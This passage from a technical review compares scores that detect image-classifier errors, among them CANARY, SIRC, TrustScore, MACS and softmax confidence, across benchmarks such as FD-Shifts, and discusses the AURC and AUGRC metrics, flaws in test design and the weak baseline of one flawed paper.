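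Gogulapati suggested an explanation but didn't test it. Most correct predictions have an MSP very close to 1, while a few have much lower values, so the standard deviation (0.074) is large compared with the differences among confident predictions. MSPs of 0.9990 and 0.9999 differ by about 0.01 standard deviations. Ordinary variation in the distance can easily reverse their order, even if that variation does little to predict errors. CANARY's percentiles should reduce this problem because they space the crowded values evenly.

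The experiment used one network and one training run, and the distance was also a weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.822 by itself. Combining scores through percentiles can still hurt detection. When Shin and Kim used their own rule to combine MSP with the reconstruction error from kernel PCA, which ignores the predicted class, the result was worse than MSP alone in six of eight cases, by up to 0.027.

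### Results on five networks

The main tests used five ImageNet classifiers, each on 77 sets of shifted images, for a total of 385 conditions. Seventy-five of the sets are ImageNet-C corruptions (15 types at five strengths). The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the classes. The table gives averages over the 77 sets, except for the clean AUROC in the second column.

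| Network | MSP's AUROC on clean images | w | AUROC, MSP → CANARY | e-AURC × 1000, MSP → CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 → 0.8545 | 58.2 → 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 → 0.8401 | 82.3 → 81.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 → 0.8576 | 61.4 → 56.9 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 → 0.8377 | 74.2 → 66.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 → 0.8406 | 87.5 → 78.0 |

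CANARY matched or beat MSP on e-AURC in 382 of the 385 conditions and on AUROC in 379. Its largest loss was 0.0002 of AUROC. It had the best e-AURC of all 20 scores in 308 conditions. It also improved on MSP in AUGRC, a related measure covered in the next section.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. In 375 of the conditions, the images are corrupted copies of the same validation photographs, so the results aren't independent. Also, a score that gives MSP a weight of 0.95 will seldom perform much worse than MSP alone. On ViT-B/16, storing 0.6 GB of training residuals reduces e-AURC by less than 1%. On EfficientNet-B4, the reduction is about 11%, which seems worthwhile for about 50 microseconds per image.

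CANARY's gains were largest on ImageNet-R, where AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841 with EfficientNet-B4. But the detector fDBD, which uses the distance from an image's features to the decision boundaries, beat CANARY on ImageNet-R with all five networks, by 0.856 to 0.829 on ViT-B/16. On corrupted photographs, fDBD did worse than MSP with all five. fDBD might still suit someone who expects mostly drawings and paintings, but CANARY is safer when the kind of image is unknown.

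### The headroom pattern

The gain grows as MSP's AUROC on clean images falls, so a user could estimate the gain before collecting any shifted images. Shin and Kim call this the "headroom law". They found it on nine ImageNet networks, including DINOv2, which learned its features without labels. Based on the published figures, the correlation between MSP's AUROC on clean images and the average gain over the 77 sets is about −0.94.

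A control experiment compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning. MSP had a clean AUROC of 0.878 on the first and 0.865 on the second. CANARY added 0.08 points to the first and 0.42 to the second. On ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs, it added almost nothing to the first and 1.04 points to the second.

Shin and Kim conclude that the quality of MSP drives the gain. The control shows that the architecture can't be the whole explanation, but fine-tuning changes the features as well as MSP, and the control covers only one pair of networks.

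Headroom also seems too simple an explanation for the difference in gains. On clean images, MSP falls short of a perfect AUROC by 0.152 on EfficientNet-B4 and by 0.122 on ViT-B/16. EfficientNet-B4 therefore has only 25% more room for improvement, yet its gain on shifted images is 11 times as large. Training may have damaged MSP's ranking on some networks, as label smoothing did in tests by Zhu and colleagues, but left useful information in the features. The other logit-based scores in the comparison didn't recover it.

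### Weaker results on CIFAR-100

On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CANARY matched or beat MSP in all 75 conditions with a ResNet-18 and in 61 of 75 with a wide residual network. In the other 14, it trailed by at most 0.0004. The average gains were also small, from 0.7915 to 0.7959 with the ResNet-18 and from 0.7871 to 0.7882 with the wide network.

The residual separated these networks' errors from their correct answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57, compared with about 0.75 for vision transformers on ImageNet. The fDBD detector reached about 0.80 on both networks, and on the wide network even a plain Mahalanobis score (0.793) beat CANARY. The features therefore contained useful information that CANARY's residual distance did not capture.

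### Feature scores that collapse on ViT-B/16

Several OOD scores that worked reasonably well on other networks failed on ViT-B/16. These are their average AUROC values over the same 77 sets:

| Score | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.853 | 0.854 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.807 | 0.423 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.822 | 0.504 |
| Distance to nearest training images of any class | 0.525 | 0.494 |

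An AUROC of 0.423 means the wrong answers tended to look more familiar than the right ones. The problem also occurs outside transformers, since ReAct's AUROC fell to 0.24 on noisy images with the ResNet-50.

The image set also matters. The same Mahalanobis score on the same ViT-B/16 reached 0.800 on ObjectNet, and Shin and Kim do not explain the difference. A good result on one network and one image set is therefore poor evidence that a feature score will work elsewhere. CANARY avoids such failures partly because it never relies on its distance alone.

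### SIRC and TrustScore

The closest earlier method is SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed for systems that should reject both errors and OOD images. It combines MSP with a second score S₂:

C = −(1 − MSP)(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₂ is either the size of the feature vector or the negative of its residual's size. The constant a is three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar images, and b is one divided by that standard deviation.

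For an image with an average S₂, the second factor is 1 + e⁻³, or about 1.05, so the ranking follows MSP. At five standard deviations below average, the factor is 1 + e², or about 8.4. An MSP of 0.90 then gives a score of −0.84, compared with −0.105 at an average S₂, and the system will probably reject the image.

With the residual size as S₂, SIRC separated correct answers from OOD images better than MSP did, with an average AUROC of 0.926 instead of 0.910, and detected ordinary errors almost as well. It isn't meant to find more errors on familiar images, because Xia and Bouganis assume that S₂ can't separate correct from wrong answers there. On a ResNet-50, the residual size had an AUROC of 0.476 for that task, which is close to chance.

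CANARY also uses a residual, but compares it with the predicted class. In Shin and Kim's tests on shifted images, the residual version of SIRC tied with CANARY on the ResNet-50 and did worse on the other four main networks. In one condition it scored 0.039 below MSP. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predicted class, because CANARY tunes its weight on labelled errors while SIRC sets its constants by a fixed rule. On DINOv2, the version of SIRC that uses feature size scored slightly higher than CANARY, 0.8550 to 0.8538.

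TrustScore, one of the baselines for SuperMentor, comes from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. Its formula is:

TrustScore = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Each distance is measured to the closest training image of that class, after an optional step that removes outliers. If a photograph is 4 units from the nearest cat and 6 from the nearest dog, and all other classes are farther away, the label "cat" scores 6/4 = 1.5. The label "dog" would score 4/6, or about 0.67, a sign that the label doesn't match the nearby training images.

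TrustScore beat the classifier's own confidence on small tabular datasets, but Jiang and colleagues found little or no improvement on larger image datasets and called CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". They also noticed that the advantage shrank as they trained a digit classifier to higher accuracy, an early sign of the headroom pattern.

Conditional redundancy would explain the weak results on images, since the ratio, much like MSP, measures how clearly an image belongs to one class instead of another. In Shin and Kim's comparison, TrustScore was one of the best feature-based scores. It reached 0.734 on ImageNet-A with ConvNeXt-B, ahead of CANARY's 0.712, but fell as much as 0.133 below MSP in other conditions.

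### Images that look typical of the wrong class

CANARY can't detect an error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. Suppose a husky photographed in snow produces the same features as an ordinary wolf. MSP is high and the residual is close to those of real wolves, so both parts of the score support the wrong label. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding the distance to the decision boundary or a signal from the raw image.

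If two images have identical penultimate features, no score computed from those features can separate them, but their features in earlier layers may still differ. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) proposes MACS, which uses 13 layers in the convolutional network VGG16 and 25 in ViT-B/16. It aims to detect ordinary errors, OOD images and attacks with a single score.

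For each layer, MACS compresses the input and assigns it to clusters learned from the training images. If 70% of the training images in a cluster were cats, membership of that cluster counts as evidence for "cat". MACS uses this evidence to estimate class probabilities for each layer and arranges them in a table with one column per layer. The score is the cosine similarity between this table and the average table for training images that the classifier confidently and correctly gave the same label. If the husky falls into clusters of mostly dogs in the middle layers, its table should differ from that of a typical wolf.

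On ordinary CIFAR-100 errors, however, MACS had a lower AUROC than MSP (0.83 vs. 0.87 on VGG16, and 0.87 vs. 0.90 on ViT-B/16). But with a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, MACS accepted slightly fewer errors than MSP (55% vs. 57% on ViT-B/16).

The extra layers helped much more with attacks that make the classifier confident in a wrong label. Against projected gradient descent on ViT-B/16, MACS separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.55 for MSP. Capelli and colleagues also set one threshold on ordinary images and applied it to errors, corruptions, OOD images and attacks. MACS wrongly accepted 53% of these on average, and MSP accepted 60%.

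MACS adds almost as much computing time as the ViT-B/16 classifier takes, and nearly three times as much as VGG16. Capelli and colleagues compared it with MSP but didn't combine the two, so we don't know whether the earlier layers reveal ordinary errors that MSP misses.

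## Benchmarks across architectures and kinds of image change

The developers of most detectors described so far designed their own tests, which used different networks, images and baselines. Jaeger and colleagues built a common test, FD-Shifts, to compare scores from four research fields that aim to stop classifiers from making mistakes without warning. No score beat softmax confidence across the whole range of images. Later benchmarks changed the metric, the type of image or the mix of known and unknown classes, and softmax confidence remained hard to beat.

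### Three requirements for a fair test

The four fields are misclassification detection, OOD detection, predictive uncertainty and selective classification, which studies when to withhold an answer. Each has its own metrics and baselines. Jaeger and colleagues set three requirements for comparing methods across the fields.

The metric must work for any score and account for how the method changes the classifier. Some methods retrain the classifier, which changes the images it gets wrong. If retraining makes it misclassify some very blurry images, those new errors may be easy to spot, so AUROC can rise even though the system has become worse.

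The test must include errors from many sources. Misclassification studies had mostly used ordinary test images, while OOD studies had used only unknown classes.

Finally, a detector must predict whether the label is wrong, not whether the image is an outlier. Guérin and colleagues made the same argument.

Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC as their main metric because it reflects both the number of errors and how well the confidence score ranks them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than softmax confidence averaged over 50 passes with dropout. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, so the averaged softmax confidence had the better AURC on both datasets.

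### What FD-Shifts contains

The benchmark uses six datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN contain small images. The others are iWildCam (wild animals photographed by automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes) and CAMELYON (tissue images from several hospitals). The shifted test images are of three kinds:

- New varieties of a known class. For example, a network may learn "fish" from four kinds of fish and then see a fifth.
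- The 15 standard corruptions, each at five strengths.
- Unknown classes, which either resemble the known ones or come from an unrelated source.

When testing on unknown classes, Jaeger and colleagues excluded the classifier's ordinary errors, so the results measure only how well a score rejects images from those classes.

The comparison uses convolutional networks on all six datasets, and much of it is repeated with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives AURC × 1000 (lower is better) for the convolutional networks. Deep Gamblers trains a classifier with an extra option to abstain and uses the output for that option as its score.

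| Test images | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout | Highest logit | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 6.38 | 5.32 | 5.39 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 with unknown classes (TinyImageNet) | 321 | 318 | 270 | 285 | 291 |
| Wild animals | 62.3 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 143 | 101 |
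| Tissue | 10.1 | 6.93 | 10.1 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
| Tissue, shifted | 143 | 151 | 143 | 132 | 218 |

### How softmax confidence ranked

Plain MSP doesn't come first in any row of the benchmark results, but each alternative to softmax confidence did well on some images and badly on others. ConfidNet's AURC was half of MSP's on tissue images but more than double MSP's on wild animals. Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC of the five on ordinary tissue images and the highest on shifted ones. The tissue results varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of the usual five.

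The most reliable method in the table is also a version of softmax confidence, averaged over 50 passes through the network with dropout. Plain MSP takes only one pass, so someone with limited computing time may still prefer it.

The highest logit depends on the overall size of the logits, which doesn't affect MSP. The highest logit did best on the unknown classes in the table and worst or nearly worst on ordinary CIFAR images. Kalita and Singh found a similar weakness in the energy score, whose AUROC for ordinary errors on their frozen convolutional networks was 0.784, compared with 0.876 for MSP. The size of the logits therefore seems to help mainly with unknown classes.

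The Mahalanobis score showed the same pattern with the vision transformer. Its AURC was lower than MSP's when TinyImageNet supplied the unknown classes for CIFAR-100 (222 against 255), but higher on ordinary CIFAR-100 images (21.4 against 14.2) and on new varieties of known classes (158 against 70).

The benchmark also tested a popular theory that splits the uncertainty in dropout's many predictions for an image into two parts. According to the theory, the average entropy of the predictions reflects ambiguity in the image, while the disagreement between them, measured as mutual information, reflects what the network hasn't learned. Mutual information should therefore work best on unknown classes, but it had no consistent advantage there. With house numbers as the unknown images, mutual information had an AURC of 453 and average entropy had 429 for a CIFAR-10 network. For a CIFAR-100 network,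 mutual information had 535 and average entropy had 544.

### AUGRC gives confident errors less weight

Traub, Bungert and colleagues argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. Three of them had earlier recommended AURC in FD-Shifts, which they created with one other person.

The problem comes from dividing by the number of accepted answers. If the most trusted answer is wrong, the error rate starts at 100%, then falls to 50%, 33% and so on, and all of these values enter the average. Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all images, accepted or not. They call this the generalized risk:

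generalized risk = P(answer is wrong and accepted)

AUGRC is the area under the curve of this risk against coverage. It ranges from 0 to 1/2, and lower is better. For ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, it depends only on the classifier's accuracy a and the detector's AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In the five-image example from the first section, the scores rank the answers right, right, wrong, right, wrong. As the system accepts them one by one, the generalized risk is 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area under the curve of 0.12. The formula gives the same area, since its two terms are 0.04 and 0.08 when a = 0.6 and the AUROC is 5/6.

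A second example shows how the two metrics can disagree. Suppose two detectors rank the same 20 answers, three of which are wrong.

| | Positions of the three errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1, 19, 20 | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| Detector B | 10, 13, 14 | 0.608 | 0.084 | 0.061 |

Detector A ranks more pairs correctly and has the better AUGRC, but its AURC is more than twice as high as B's because of the single error at the top. Neither metric is enough to choose a detector, because the better one depends on how many answers the system accepts. With nine accepted, the system makes one error using A and none using B. With 18, it makes one using A and three using B. If the number of accepted answers is roughly known, comparing the detectors at that coverage is more useful.

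On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that Deep Gamblers had better accuracy and a better ranking than the entropy of dropout predictions, but a worse AURC. Much of the difference in AURC came from a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC may therefore penalise a detector for giving high confidence to a correct answer when the label is wrong.

Ranking the 13 scores by AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six FD-Shifts datasets. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers' own score rose from eighth place to third. But no score consistently beat MSP by AUGRC either.

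AUGRC still depends on accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network in FD-Shifts was 94.35% accurate and MSP had an AUROC of 0.937, which gives an AUGRC of about 0.0049. Roughly a third of this would remain even if the ranking were perfect. AUGRC, like AURC, is therefore best suited to judging a classifier and its detector together.

### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker) compared nine scores, including softmax confidence, on six datasets. Three contained 28×28-pixel images of colon tissue, kidney cells and organs in CT scans. The other three contained larger chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the comparison covers ordinary errors but not errors on shifted images.

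They trained every classifier with dropout wherever possible, even when the confidence score didn't need it. Earlier studies had often compared dropout methods with a softmax baseline from a network trained without dropout, so differences in the results could come from the training as well as the score.

No method consistently beat softmax confidence, and the methods that needed less compute gave the same result when repeated with two other architectures. Ensembles of three networks were more accurate (on kidney cells, for example, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.2%), but they didn't consistently rank the errors better. The study used AUROC because an ensemble's higher accuracy would by itself improve its AURC.

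TrustScore worked well on some datasets but did significantly worse than softmax confidence on kidney cells and chest X-rays. The classes overlapped more in maps of these two datasets' features, so the distance to the nearest other class was probably less informative.

Softmax confidence was a strong baseline, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but it was not safe. On most datasets, a threshold that rejected 20% of the correct answers still accepted a large share of the errors. Kalita and Singh cite a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best in every setting.

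### Scoring errors and unknown classes together

FD-Shifts tests ordinary errors and unknown classes separately, but a deployed system has to handle both. Li and colleagues therefore put images of known and unknown classes in one test set in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Their system accepts an answer only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds.

Their first metric, DS-F1 ("DS" stands for double scoring), combines two shares:

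- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.
- Recall is the share of all familiar images that the system accepts and labels correctly.

DS-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at the best pair of thresholds. Suppose a test contains 100 familiar and 100 unknown images. The system accepts 60 correct and 5 wrong answers on familiar images, and 15 answers on unknown images. Precision is 60/80, recall is 60/100, and F1 is 0.67. If the classifier labels only 80 of the familiar images correctly, a perfect detector can reach at most 0.89.

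The second metric, DS-AURC, extends AURC to two thresholds. Coverage is the share of familiar images accepted. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so the metric uses the pair with the lowest error rate.

MSP did well even when the test included images from unknown classes. With a DeiT-B transformer on ImageNet and unknown classes that resembled the known ones, no other score on its own had a lower AURC than MSP's 0.241. GradNorm's was 0.532. Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP lowered the AURC to 0.226. When the unknown classes were clearly different, the same addition lowered it from 0.098 to 0.077, a larger relative improvement.

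Changing the training could help more than adding a second score. SURE+, a training recipe from Li and colleagues, combines stronger image augmentation with methods that make the weights more stable. On CIFAR-100 with unknown classes similar to the known ones, MSP alone had an AURC of 0.202 after ordinary training and 0.173 after SURE+. The gain was much larger than the best OOD score had brought, though part of it came from accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

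Changes that raise accuracy don't always improve performance on the joint task. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy by half a point and separated CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits better, but it made MSP much worse at the joint task, with an AURC of 0.258.

Choosing the thresholds can also matter more than choosing the scores. In the earlier test on handwritten digits, adding ReAct to MSP raised the F1 score by 1.6 points, and using the best thresholds for the digits would have raised it by another 5.9 points.

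### How test design can decide the winner

The choice of baseline matters most, because a test that leaves out MSP, as GIT's classification tests did, can't show whether a detector improves on a score the classifier already provides. Even when a paper includes MSP, the rounding errors described in the first section can lower its measured performance.

The tester usually chooses how strong a perturbation is, and this choice can reverse the order of two detectors. Kalita and Singh attacked CIFAR-10 images at three strengths and measured how well several scores separated attacked from clean images. These are the AUROC values:

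| Largest change per pixel | MSP | Mahalanobis | Consistency score | Movement of the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.723 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.875 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

The consistency score clearly outperforms Mahalanobis on the weakest attack and clearly underperforms it on the strongest, so the result of a comparison that uses only one of these attacks depends on which one is used.

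Detectors also look better when they are trained on the same kind of perturbation used to test them, as Kalita and Singh's combined score did on noisy images. Such a result applies only to users who already know which kind of perturbation to expect and have labelled examples of it.

An average over many corruptions can hide large differences, as it did for the consistency score, which helped on noise and hurt on blur. Merging the images into a single test set before computing AUROC can raise a detector's score even if it can't identify errors within any one corruption. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 blurred images and 50 of 100 noisy ones correctly, and a detector gives every blurred image a score of 1 and every noisy image a score of 0. Within each group, all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the merged set, it is about 0.74, because most correct answers are on blurred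 images and most errors are on noisy ones.

Results from one architecture may not hold for another. In FD-Shifts, averaging predictions over dropout samples lowered the AURC (lower is better) on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 93.0 to 81.4 with the convolutional network, but raised it from 9.8 to 18.2 with the vision transformer. On shifted tissue images, it raised the transformer's AURC from 62.5 to 304.

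A single unusual network can also create a correlation. Kalita and Singh tested whether networks with more consistent predictions on clean images are more accurate on corrupted images than their clean accuracy suggests. The rank correlation was 0.79 across 13 networks, but it fell to 0.19 when they left out one badly calibrated network and refitted the expected accuracies on a different scale.

### A worked case: spectral analysis of activations

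*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.790 ± 0.253 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.505 for MSP. This comparison has several of the faults described above.

The detector treats the activations at five points in a ResNet-50 as signals. At each point it computes 112 numbers, which include measures of the activations' frequencies and their patterns at several scales, along with simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network then processes the five sets in order and outputs the probability of an error. The network is trained first on ordinary errors, then on rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally on adversarial ones.

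The MSP baseline is the main problem. An AUROC of 0.505 means that softmax confidence carries almost no information about errors. Arunan attributes the low baselines to the difficulty of detecting ordinary errors, but other studies of the same task on CIFAR-10 found much higher values for MSP:

| Study | Networks | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Arunan | ResNet-50, 94% accurate | 0.505 |
| Kalita and Singh | Frozen convolutional networks | 0.883 |
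| Kalita and Singh | Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 |
| Gogulapati | ResNet-18, 93% accurate | 0.923 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | VGG-13, 94% accurate | 0.937 |

Differences in accuracy can't explain the gap, since the VGG-13 was about as accurate as the ResNet-50. Rounding is also an unlikely cause, because when Jaeger and colleagues stored a vision transformer's logits in 16 bits, rounding affected 92% of the images and the AUROC was still 0.693. A mistake in the code, such as matching scores to the wrong labels, would give values close to 0.5, but the paper doesn't include enough detail to confirm that this happened. If MSP's true value is near 0.92, the detector's average is well below the baseline.

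The average is also unreliable. The three training runs had AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one did no better than chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for their mean extends from about 0.16 to above 1, the highest possible AUROC.

The two good runs may also overstate how well the detector works. CIFAR-10 has no official validation set, and Arunan describes both the detector's training examples and its test examples as coming from "the validation set". If the training and test examples overlap, the detector could have memorised some of the errors.

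The proposed explanation has little support either. Arunan proposes that the frequencies in the activations change more from layer to layer when the classifier is wrong. This change averaged 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. The difference is statistically significant because the test used 10,000 images, but if both groups follow normal distributions, a difference this small would give an AUROC of only about 0.54. Removing the frequency features from the detector raised its AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, but each version was run only once, so the comparison can't show whether the features help or hurt.

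In a preliminary test with a ResNet-18, the detector's AUROC was 0.519. Arunan suggests that the method needs a deeper network, but one of the three ResNet-50 runs also failed, so unstable training could explain both results.

### What a comparison should report

A comparison of error detectors is informative if it reports:

- the AUROC of MSP on the same classifier and images, computed with 64-bit numbers, along with the classifier's accuracy
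- AUGRC or the error rate at a stated coverage, if any of the methods change the classifier
- separate results for clean images and for each type and strength of perturbation
- which images the developers used to train the detector and set its thresholds, with at least one test on a kind of change that those images didn't include
- results on several architectures, including a convolutional network and a transformer
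- the number of errors in each test set and the result of every training run
- how much the detector adds when combined with MSP, and how much computing time it needs
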